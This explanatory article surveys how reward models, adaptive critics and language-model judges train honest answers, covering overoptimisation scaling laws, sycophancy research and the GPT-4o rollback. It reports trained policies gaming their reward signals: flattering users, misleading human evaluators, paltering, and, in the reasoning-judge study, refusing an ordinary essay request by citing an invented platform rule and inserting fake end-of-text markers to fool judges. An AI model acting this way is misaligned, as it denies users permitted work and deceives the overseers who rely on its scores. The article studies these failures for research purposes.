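# Adaptive critics and frozen reward models as training signals for honest answers

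## Reward models, critics and judges: what is being compared

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its outputs and adjusting it to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers of large language models, the systems that generate text in products such as ChatGPT, use it late in training, after a model has learned to predict text. The score is called the reward, and the language model that learns from it is called the policy. People cannot grade every answer produced during this training, so another model usually supplies the reward. Developers can keep that model frozen, so that it stays the same while the policy trains against it. Or they can train the policy against a critic, a model that looks for faults in the policy's answers, and train the critic too, which makes it adaptive. The choice matters because a policy can learn to give answers that score well without being honest,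 and an adaptive critic may be harder to exploit this way than a frozen model.

### Where the reward comes from

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used it to train simulated robots and Atari-playing programs from people's choices between pairs of one- to two-second video clips. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) set the pattern for language models, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) treats its method as the canonical recipe.

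It begins with a model that already follows instructions. People then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. From those choices developers fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The usual formula, which *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) gives in compact form, turns two such numbers into the probability that a person prefers answer *y₁* to answer *y₂*:

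$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *r* is the reward model's score, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. The formula has no term for truth, so a reward model fitted this way learns whatever made people choose one answer over the other, including tone and length.

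In the last step the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy toward the answers that scored well. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, so the policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where π is the policy, π_ref the starting model, and *D*_KL the distance between them. A large β keeps the policy close to home; a small one, as Lambert puts it, leaves the optimiser freer to chase reward.

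Two variants change the source of the reward. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model acts as judge, and its verdict on an answer sets the reward. A judge can also be a person, and the verdict can concern a whole exchange about the answer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program compares the answer with a known correct one. Lambert says the name RLVR comes from Tülu 3, an open training recipe that he and colleagues published in late 2024, and that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 made RLVR famous. Real training runs mix these sources. The final stage of DeepSeek R1's training combined verifiable rewards with preference reward models, and by 2026 leading models went through many rounds of training, so few of them are examples of a single method.

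RLVR seems the obvious choice where it is available, but a biography, a summary or a piece of advice has no single reference answer, so the reward has to come from a proxy. The proxy has errors, and a policy trained against it tends to exploit them, which is called reward hacking. The result is overoptimisation, in which the measured reward keeps rising while true quality falls. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) lists sycophancy, bragging and misleading the user among the habits that such errors tend to reward.

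### Honest is not the same as correct

An honest answer states what the model takes to be true, with the confidence it has, and admits what it does not know. A correct answer matches the facts. An answer can easily be one without being the other, as hypothetical replies to a simple question show. The correct answer to that question is Ulm, in Germany.

| The model's belief, and the setting | Reply to "Where was Albert Einstein born?" | Honest | Correct |
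|---|---|---|---|
| Ulm, with 80% confidence | "Ulm, I'm about 80% sure." | yes | yes |
| New York City | "In New York City." | yes | no |
| New York City, but the user insists on Ulm | "In Ulm, as you say." | no | yes |
| Ulm, but the user insists on Munich | "Yes, Munich." | no | no |
| Ulm, but the user insists on Munich | "No, it was Ulm." | yes | yes |
| None | "I don't know." | yes | nothing to mark |

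The table doesn't show whether the first reply is calibrated. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses calibration to mean that a model which claims 80% confidence is right about 80% of the time, which is a property of many answers together. A model can report its confidence faithfully and still be badly calibrated if that confidence is misplaced. Calibration is awkward to measure in language models because, as *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, they often express confidence through verbal hedges instead of numbers.

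Sycophancy is agreeing with the user's beliefs, including false ones, to win approval. Both replies that give way to the user are sycophantic, though one of them happens to be correct. "No, it was Ulm" is not sycophantic. A flat contradiction that the model had no reason to believe would also not be sycophantic, so resisting the user doesn't prove honesty either.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures honesty separately from correctness. Each of its 1,500 examples pairs a prompt that gives the model a reason to assert something false with neutral questions about the same fact. The model's belief is the answer it gives consistently to the neutral questions. The benchmark counts a statement as a lie if it contradicts that belief, even if the statement is true, and counts a belief as inaccurate if it is false. Across 27 models, accuracy rose strongly with the computing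 power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60). The models date from early 2025 or before, and the honesty score is lenient because it doesn't count dodging the question as lying. Still, the results are evidence about honesty itself, and they are enough to show that models that answer more accurately are not necessarily more honest.

Most training experiments still measure correctness, because a checker needs only a reference answer, whereas someone has to infer a belief from repeated questioning. *Alignment for Honesty* (2023) hypothesizes that, on general-knowledge questions, a wrong answer from a widely used model is more likely to be made up than to reflect a false belief, which would make correctness a tolerable substitute for honesty. This hypothesis concerns plain questions, not the pressure prompts of Ren and colleagues, under which a model contradicts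 an answer it otherwise gives.

Scoring correctness also misses problems when no one is pressuring the model. It gives a lucky guess the same credit as knowledge. It does not account for stated confidence, so a model can become less calibrated while its accuracy holds steady. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that, in their own mathematics experiments, checking the final answer passes correct results that rest on faulty reasoning. Scoring truthfulness instead can reward a model for not answering. *TruthfulQA* (2021), a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, counts "I don't know" as true, so a model that replies "No comment" to everything would count as perfectly truthful. The test therefore scores informativeness separately.

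### Four arrangements

Training set-ups differ in which parts learn and which stay put.

| Arrangement | What learns besides the policy | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen scorer | nothing | the reward model or judge |
| Retrained reward model | the reward model | the people or model labelling the new data |
| Checked critic | the critic | the validator |
| Judged critic | the critic | the judge |

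A validator is an outside check, such as a reference text or a program test, that decides whether a critic's objection is true.

The same example can be given to all four. *RLAC* (2025) trains a policy against an adversarial critic. Its instructions to the critic include a four-sentence biography of Einstein whose second sentence falsely says he was born in New York City. The other sentences cover his Nobel Prize, relativity and his famous equation. Suppose a policy has just written this biography.

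A frozen reward model gives the paragraph a single score, which may well be high because the prose is fluent and most of the content is right. If the reward model is insensitive to wrong birthplaces, it will stay insensitive throughout training, so the reward won't discourage the policy from inventing them. A frozen judge in RLAIF has the same weakness, although it can reason about the text before giving a verdict.

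Retraining a reward model means collecting new comparisons of the policy's current outputs. For example, a rater sees an answer saying Einstein was born in New York beside one saying Ulm and prefers the second, and the reward model learns from that choice before the next round of policy training. RLHF began this way. Christiano and colleagues trained the policy, collected comparisons and fitted the reward model concurrently, with each process feeding the next. They reported that gathering feedback during training kept the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. Their tasks were games and simulated movement, so this finding is about task performance and is not direct evidence about honesty. Retraining also depends on the raters' knowledge, because comparisons by people who do not know where Einstein was born will not teach the reward model the answer.

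In *RLAC*, the critic must pick one sentence, give a reason, and state the suspect claim in at most eight words, in this case that Einstein was born in New York City. The validator first confirms that the sentence contains the claim, which stops the critic from inventing errors, and then checks the claim against Wikipedia. The claim is false, so the critic gets a reward of 1 and the policy gets 0. If the critic had picked the sentence on relativity, the claim would have held up and the policy would have received the 1. This rewards the critic for finding real mistakes, and as the policy stops making one kind of mistake, the critic can move on to another. But each objection covers only one claim, so a second error in the paragraph isn't penalized until a later objection targets it.

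A judged critic writes its objection without a reference text, and a judge reads the question, the answer and the objection and decides whether the answer stands. Kenton and colleagues trained a policy this way on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. They sampled the judge's verdict eight times and rewarded the policy with the share of votes in its favour, *r*, and the critic with the remainder, 1 − *r*. In the biography example, six votes for the answer would give the policy 0.75 and the critic 0.25. An objection that names Ulm should lose the policy votes if the judge knows the fact or can be persuaded of it, but an equally confident objection that wrongly names Munich might lose it just as many.

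This last set-up is a form of judged debate, in which models argue for and against an answer and a judge decides who wins. The idea comes from OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), which proposed a human judge and gave the example of two agents debating where someone should go on holiday. One agent recommends Alaska, and the other recommends Bali because it is warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and the second answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The argument narrows until it reaches a claim simple enough for the judge to settle. OpenAI also warned that people might be poor judges of even the simplest disputed facts, or might believe whatever they want to believe. Researchers also use "debate" to describe several models exchanging answers and revising them toward a common or majority answer, with no judge or winner. "Multi-agent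 discussion" is a clearer name for that.

Every method in the table has at least one fixed part. Kenton and colleagues, for example, never update their judge, so a policy trained under it faces a critic that learns and a judge that does not, and both policy and critic can learn the judge's blind spots. Adaptive and frozen signals therefore differ in degree, according to how much of the system learns and how firmly the fixed parts are tied to facts. A Wikipedia lookup and a small language model are both fixed, but the language model is easier to mislead.

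A checked critic differs from an ordinary frozen reward model in two ways, because the critic learns and the reward has access to an outside source of truth, the validator. If the policy trained with the critic performs better, either difference could be the cause. Separating them requires a further experiment that keeps the validator but freezes the critic.

### The measures

KL divergence (the *D*_KL of the training formula) measures how much the trained policy's outputs differ from those of the starting model. It is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one, averaged over the answers the trained policy gives. If the starting model gave two possible answers to a question equally often, and the trained policy gives them 90% and 10% of the time, the divergence is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, or about 0.37. If the probabilities had not changed, it would be zero.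 A policy that has learned to get birthplaces right may have the same divergence as one that has learned to flatter, so researchers plot quality against KL divergence to see whether they rise together.

Best-of-*n* optimizes against a reward model without training anything. The model writes *n* answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the procedure keeps the highest-scoring answer. A larger *n* selects more strongly for whatever the reward model scores highly, including answers it overrates by mistake. Best-of-*n* is therefore a way to study how a reward fails that takes little compute.

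Factual precision is the share of an answer's factual claims that are true. FactScore, the version that *RLAC* uses, splits a biography into small separate claims and checks each against Wikipedia. In one of that paper's tests, an untrained model's eight-sentence biographies contained on average 22.51 correct claims and 11.97 incorrect ones, for a precision of 22.51 / 34.48, or 0.653. Precision alone can mislead, because a policy can raise it by saying less, and it can also rise while the number of errors increases. In the four-sentence test on a smaller model, training against a fixed reward model raised precision from 0.610 to 0.626 but also raised incorrect claims per biography from 6.43 to 8.69. The counts are therefore needed alongside the ratio, though all of these figures measure correctness.

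The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) measures how well the judge's verdicts match the truth, using four counts: correct answers accepted (*a*), incorrect answers accepted (*b*), correct answers rejected (*c*) and incorrect answers rejected (*d*).

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

On the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), a perfect judge scores 1, a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0, and one that is always wrong scores −1. The MCC is useful because a judge can have high accuracy even if it accepts most incorrect answers. Suppose that 75 of 100 answers are correct. A judge that accepts 70 of the correct answers and 20 of the 25 incorrect ones has an accuracy of 75% and an MCC of 0.19. A judge that accepts 60 of the correct answers and 10 of the incorrect ones has the same accuracy, but its MCC is 0.38.

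Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking in their experiments as a fall in the judge's MCC during training. MCC can also fall without any exploitation, because a policy that has stopped making easy mistakes leaves only hard ones for the judge to catch. The fall is convincing evidence of exploitation when the reward rises and the policy's accuracy declines at the same time, and Kenton and colleagues track all three measures.

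## How answers come to exploit a frozen reward model

Developers usually test a reward model on pairs of answers held out from its training data, counting how often it scores the labeller's preferred answer higher. A reward model can do very well on this test and still be a poor training signal. The test pairs resemble the reward model's training data, but training a policy against the reward model pushes the policy toward whatever answers score highest, which may look quite different.

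### Why an accurate proxy fails

Suppose that 1% of a model's answers to some question contain an invented citation. The reward model scores those answers above all the others, although they are the worst, and ranks every other pair correctly. Only about 2% of random pairs include an invented citation, so the reward model is right about 98% of the time. But best-of-*n* selects an answer with an invented citation whenever the sample contains one. That happens about 10% of the time with 10 samples, 63% of the time with 100, and almost always with 1,000. The reward model's accuracy on random pairs is the same in all three cases, so it doesn't show how often best-of-*n* selects an invented citation.

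Reinforcement learning leads to the same result gradually. When an answer with an invented citation scores well, training makes such answers slightly more likely, so more of them appear in the next batch. The policy soon writes kinds of answers that were rare or absent when people labelled the data. The frozen reward model still scores them by extending patterns that nobody checked on answers like these.

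Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, sorted the possible causes using an existing classification of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Random error is the mildest cause. Let the reward model's score be $\hat X = X + Z$, where *X* is an answer's true quality and *Z* is independent noise. If both follow a normal distribution, the expected quality of an answer with score $\hat x$ is

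$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat X = \hat x] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \big(\hat x - \mathbb{E}[\hat X]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

When noise and quality vary equally, the fraction is one half, so an answer that scores two points above average is on average only one point better. Quality rises by less than the score, but it keeps rising however hard the policy optimises, so noise of this kind can't explain why quality falls.

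Quality falls only if the relation between score and quality changes as the policy changes. Answer length is the standard example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit, and the policy will keep adding words after they have stopped helping. Gao and colleagues saw optimised policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. The longer answers in the training data might also have been better only because they were more informative, and padding an answer doesn't make it informative.

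In "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization", Gao, Schulman and Hilton considered a policy that actively manipulates the reward model. They thought their models, from the GPT-3 family, were too weak to do this, and warned that their results might not extend to models that could.

### The rise and fall of true quality

Measuring the fall with human judgments would be too expensive, so Gao and colleagues replaced the humans with a model. They took a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, called it the "gold" reward model, and treated its scores as the truth. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers by marking the answer with the higher gold score as the better one. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. Finally, they optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each frozen proxy and scored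 the results with the gold model.

The proxy's score kept climbing, while the gold score rose and then fell. For example, the two scores diverged on best-of-*n* answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", where the proxy had 12 million parameters.

| Samples (*n*) | Answer with the highest proxy score | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
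| 10 | a sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 to 1,000 | a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The model found the right answer within ten tries, but further searching replaced it with "tornado". A single question doesn't follow the smooth curve that appears when many are averaged, and here the gold score recovers at the end. The gold score also rates "pothole" above "sponge". It stands in for a labeller's preference, so these experiments measure general quality as rated by a model, and only indirectly measure correctness or honesty.

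Averaged over many questions, the gold score followed two simple formulas. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence, and set the gold score of the starting model to zero. Then

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficient α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how strongly overoptimisation reduces it. Each method has its own values, which depend on the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula from data up to *n* = 1,000, then tested it up to *n* = 60,000, and it still held. They found the reinforcement learning formula by trying several, and it can't be right very close to the start because its slope is infinite there.

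The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-*n* the slope is α − 2βd, so

$$d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R(d^*) = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

and the whole gain has gone at d = α/β, twice as far out. For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β, which gives

$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R(d^*) = \beta\, e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

and the gain has gone at $e^{\alpha/\beta}$, about 2.7 times as far out as the peak.

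This example uses α = 0.8 and β = 0.2 for best-of-*n*, chosen only for easy arithmetic. The KL divergence of best-of-*n* is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so we can place each value of *n* on the curve.

| Samples (*n*) | KL divergence | *d* | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.67 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 0.80 (peak) |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.53 |
| 24 million | 16.00 | 4.00 | 0 |

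Ten samples capture most of the available gain. Increasing the number of samples from 147 to 60,000 takes about 400 times as much computing and loses a third of the gain.

For reinforcement learning, take α = 0.6 and β = 0.2. The gold score peaks at 1.48 when d = e², or 7.4, which is a KL divergence of 55. It falls to 0.88 at a divergence of 225 and to zero at 403. Reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence than best-of-*n* for the same improvement, because every step moves the policy on from where the previous step left it. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence is a fair measure of how hard one method has optimised, but not a way to compare two methods.

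A developer who sees only the proxy's score gets no sign of the peak in either case.

### What moves the peak

Larger reward models were harder to exploit. In the best-of-*n* runs, both coefficients changed smoothly with the number of parameters, roughly in line with its logarithm. In the reinforcement learning runs, a single α fitted every reward model, and only β fell as the models grew. Even a small drop in β has a large effect because β appears in an exponent. In the example above, lowering β by a tenth, from 0.20 to 0.18, moves the peak from a KL divergence of 55 to 106 and raises the best gold score from 1.48 to 1.86.

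More data helped too, though less predictably. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times left the gold score unchanged, while training on 8,000 different ones improved it substantially.

Making the policy larger had surprisingly little effect. A 6-billion-parameter policy began with better answers than the 1.2-billion one and gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Only two sizes were tested, so this is weak evidence about much larger models.

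The KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting model, so it had the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues cautioned that this result could depend on their training settings.

The same problem occurs in direct preference optimisation and related methods, which train the policy directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters on summarisation with three such methods, using GPT-4's preferences to measure quality. Quality again rose and then fell as KL divergence grew, and some runs peaked after a quarter of the data. The reinforcement learning formula fitted well, but a simple quadratic in *d* fitted about equally well, so the results give little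 reason to rely on the formula's exact shape. They also checked how accurately each trained policy's implied reward picked the preferred answer. Among models of the same size, that accuracy had no discernible relation to the quality of the policy's summaries.

### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* the KL divergence the policy may spend, the achievable gain grows roughly as

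$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

They get there by treating optimisation as a selection problem. Imagine a large pool of possible answers whose true quality follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of *n* independent draws beats the average by about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$. Two things limit how many draws the policy can effectively choose from. A budget of *K* lets it single out roughly the best of $e^K$ answers. The data set a separate limit, because *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different answers, and the data contain no information about the quality of the rest. If a fraction *p* of all answers is relevant to a given prompt, the gain can't exceed

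$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

This limit applies to any way of using the comparisons, so a better reward model cannot overcome it. Aouad and colleagues also prove that a well-chosen set of comparisons comes within a constant factor of the limit.

In practice, the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the data. If 10,000 comparisons bear on a prompt (*pM* = 10,000), the limit stops rising at a divergence of 9.9. With ten times as many, it stops at 12.2. Moving the policy further gains nothing more from those comparisons and only leaves more room to exploit errors. The benefit of extra data also grows slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by 40%, and doubling it from there would take about 8 × 10²¹ comparisons.

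Aouad and colleagues tested the formula using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. They trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest gold score that best-of-*n* reached with up to 8,192 answers per prompt. In the main experiment, which used the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak score, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for *M*.

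But plain log *M* explained 99.0%, and it fitted the smallest proxy slightly better when the labels were noisy. The tests clearly separate the two only for the larger proxies with noiseless labels. The experiments do establish that returns to data are roughly logarithmic.

The new law describes how high the peak in quality can be but not how quickly quality falls afterwards, so it adds to Gao and colleagues' curves without replacing them. The experiments behind it involved no human preferences or actual policy training. They used best-of-*n* and also reweighted a fixed set of sampled answers to imitate a trained policy. Reinforcement learning can lead a policy to answers that no such sample contains.

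### When the labels themselves reward the wrong answer

In both sets of experiments the gold score is right by definition, so only the proxy can be wrong. Gao and colleagues named this as the main limitation of their work. Real labels come from people who may prefer an answer that merely looks good, and a reward model that predicts their preferences perfectly will reward that answer too. This error is more worrying for honesty than the proxy's, because more data of the same kind or a larger reward model won't fix it.

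The early evidence is about sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) examined the preference model (another name for a reward model) used for Anthropic's Claude 2. The experimenters ran best-of-*n* against it twice, first unmodified and then with each conversation it saw beginning with the user asking for truthful answers and the assistant agreeing. The unmodified version consistently selected more sycophantic answers than the modified one. Both runs used the same network, so it apparently could favour less sycophantic answers but did not do so by default.

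*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* also compared answers that corrected a user's mistaken belief with well-written answers that went along with it. Both people and preference models sometimes chose the sycophantic answer. In existing data on human preferences, people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. This evidence is about truthfulness under social pressure, which is closer to honesty than a test score is, but it doesn't establish what the answering model believed.

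*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* reports mixed findings on whether human feedback causes sycophancy, though researchers often cite it as showing that it does. Optimising against the preference model sometimes reduced sycophancy, and the model was already sycophantic before its RLHF training began.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defends a version of the original account, in which comparison data produce a biased reward and optimisation then amplifies the bias. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined three preference datasets, separating cases where agreeing with the user was appropriate from cases where it wasn't. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins often occurred where agreement was appropriate. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) goes further and argues that preference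 training plays only a secondary part, adding that many papers have repeated the opposite claim without testing it.

Preference rewards now seem unlikely to be the main source of sycophancy, but they don't reliably penalise it. That is still a serious fault in a training signal meant to produce honest answers, because a policy that starts out sycophantic can stay that way and score well.

People also accept wrong answers that have nothing to do with their own opinions. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) had people judge a model's answers to difficult reading questions and the programs it wrote, before and after RLHF, with three to ten minutes for each. After training, the model was no better at either task, but the rate at which people accepted its wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programs.

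Nobody had designed the training to produce misleading answers. The experimenters also tried probing, which looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. Probing was a leading method for catching models deliberately trained to mislead, but it did not work on these models. The study measures whether answers are correct and how well people can judge that, so a model could produce the same result by becoming more persuasive about things it wrongly took to be true.

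*Machine Bullshit* (2025) comes somewhat closer to measuring honesty. It counted four habits that show little regard for truth: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims, and paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements. After RLHF, evaluators gave more than 80% of answers the top rating, a 48% increase. All four habits also became more common in a test where the model acts as a shopping assistant. Paltering is especially hard to catch by fact-checking, because every sentence in a paltering answer can pass.

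### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. By the 27th it was clear that the model was flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive decisions. On the 28th the company began restoring the previous version.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, each with its own weight, and for this update it had added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. That signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes rate agreeable answers more highly. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. An earlier OpenAI statement, *Sycophancy in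 GPT‑4o*, gives a simpler explanation, that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The checks before release missed the problem for a related reason. OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their ratings, their preferences between answers and how much they used it. But the model had been trained partly to win users' approval, so the trial couldn't show that approval had become a bad guide. None of the release checks tested specifically for sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went with the users' response, which it later called the wrong decision.

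This is a company's early assessment of its own mistake. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. The case is good evidence that a mixture of reward signals can make a widely used model more sycophantic without the developer noticing. It doesn't show how much of the shift came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because the assessment includes no experiment that removes only those ratings.

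### Judges that reason

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a frozen language model judge is safer to train against when it reasons about an answer before scoring it.

They kept Gao and colleagues' basic design but used newer models. The gold-standard judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI that reasons before it answers. It scored answers from 0 to 9 on instruction following, helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness. They then trained smaller judges, based on Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to reproduce its scores from about 164,000 examples. The plain judges learned to output a score directly. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and scores, and were then trained with reinforcement learning to match those scores. Finally, they trained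 three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters against the frozen judges for up to 1,200 steps.

With plain judges, the result was what Gao and colleagues would have predicted. Most policies eventually earned the top score of 9 from the judge that trained them, while the gold judge rated them lower and lower. A larger judge delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, but even the 14-billion one didn't prevent it. Adding a KL penalty didn't either. (Kenton and colleagues' policy, when it trained on mathematics without a critic, hacked its frozen judge too.)

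Reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters seemed to solve the problem. The gold judge's scores for the policies trained with them kept rising, slowly at first and then very quickly after somewhere between 700 and 1,000 steps.

The experimenters then read the answers. One user had asked for at least 350 words on which habits a person should change to become successful. A policy trained from Llama-3.1-8B refused, citing a platform rule against writing essays. After the refusal, it added a line marking the end of the response, a note that the response had correctly refused, and a quotation of the supposed rule, which banned essays, personal development plans and text of any specified length. No such rule existed, but the gold judge treated it as real and gave the answer a 9 on the grounds that the refusal complied with it. All of the more than 100 outputs that the experimenters inspected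 used this strategy.

Liu and colleagues had expected some trickery, so their instructions to the judge already included rules against answers designed to inflate their own scores. They rewrote the instructions several times to target this trick, but it still worked on the gold judge.

The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. In Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. The Llama policy scored 89.6% on the benchmark's creative writing questions, between Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and OpenAI's o3 (92.4%), but only 39.1% on a set of harder general questions. Policies trained from the two Qwen models did worse on the benchmark, possibly because the starting models differ.

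Another Llama policy, trained against a reasoning judge that compares two answers at a time, scored even higher, with 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder questions. Its answers contained fake end-of-text markers, self-praise, and requirements that the user had never made. GPT-4.1 tended to treat those requirements as the user's and marked the competing answer down for missing them.

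Ordinary tests of the judges did not predict any of this. Liu and colleagues measured how closely each small judge agreed with the gold judge on a fixed set of answers, with 100 meaning perfect agreement.

| Judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold judge's scores for the trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, 14 billion parameters | 87.8 | rose, then fell |
| Plain, 14 billion, given gold-written marking criteria | 89.7 | rose, then fell |
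| Reasoning, 4 billion | 85.9 | kept rising |
| Reasoning, 8 billion | 89.3 | kept rising |

The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge less than either plain judge did, yet policies trained against it scored well with the gold judge, while those trained against the plain judges did not. Reasoning judges lost this advantage when they were trained by reinforcement learning alone, without copying the gold judge's reasoning. They also lost much of it when their reasoning was short. A judge trained on reasoning that averaged 43 tokens led to much more reward hacking than one whose reasoning averaged about 980.

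One plausible explanation is that the small judges copied the gold judge's weaknesses along with its reasoning. A policy that learned to exploit a small judge would then have learned to exploit the gold judge too. Liu and colleagues didn't test this directly. If it is right, the ablations show only that longer reasoning makes exploits transfer better between judges, not that it makes a judge harder to exploit.

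The study measures how highly judges rate answers, not whether the answers are correct or what the policies believed, although an invented rule presented as real is hard to call honest. It also exposes a weakness in the method that began with Gao and colleagues. A gold model can reveal reward hacking only where its errors differ from the proxy's. Here the training judge, the gold judge and, on creative writing, an outside benchmark all rated the Llama policy highly, and people discovered the failure by reading its answers.

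## Hardening or retraining the reward model

A developer who finds that a policy exploits its reward model can try to repair the reward model. The smallest change is to make the reward model harder to fool before policy training, then freeze it as usual. The developer can also retrain it periodically on the policy's latest answers, or update it at every step of policy training. In all of these set-ups, the reward model only gives scores, and no part of the system has to explain what is wrong with an answer.

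### Stronger, then frozen

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, tried to stop a reward model from learning accidental features of preferred answers, such as their length. Their reward model, InfoRM, compresses each answer into a short list of numbers and computes the score from that list alone. Its training aims to maximise

$$I(S;Y) - \beta\, I(X;S \mid Y)$$

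where *X* is the text, *Y* records which answer people preferred, *S* is the compressed version, and *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The first term favours a compressed version that predicts people's choices. The second penalises keeping anything else about the text, and β here sets how heavy that penalty is. Mutual information is hard to calculate for long texts, so in practice InfoRM adds noise to the compressed version and training penalises its distance from a fixed normal distribution. A feature tends to survive only if it improves the predictions by more than it costs to keep.

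InfoRM can't remove a feature that swayed the labellers. If they preferred flattery, flattery helps to predict *Y*, so its training objective favours keeping it.

Miao and colleagues also noticed that when a policy exploited its reward model, its compressed answers landed far from those of the starting model. They measured how far with the Mahalanobis distance,

$$D(s) = \sqrt{(s-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(s-\mu)}$$

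where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the starting model's compressed answers. The distance adjusts for how much answers normally vary. A shift of 0.5 counts as 5 in a direction where the standard deviation is 0.1, but as only 0.5 where it is 1. They subtracted a multiple of *D* from the reward during policy training. A KL penalty discourages changes in the wording itself, whereas this one lets the wording change as long as the compressed version stays within its usual range.

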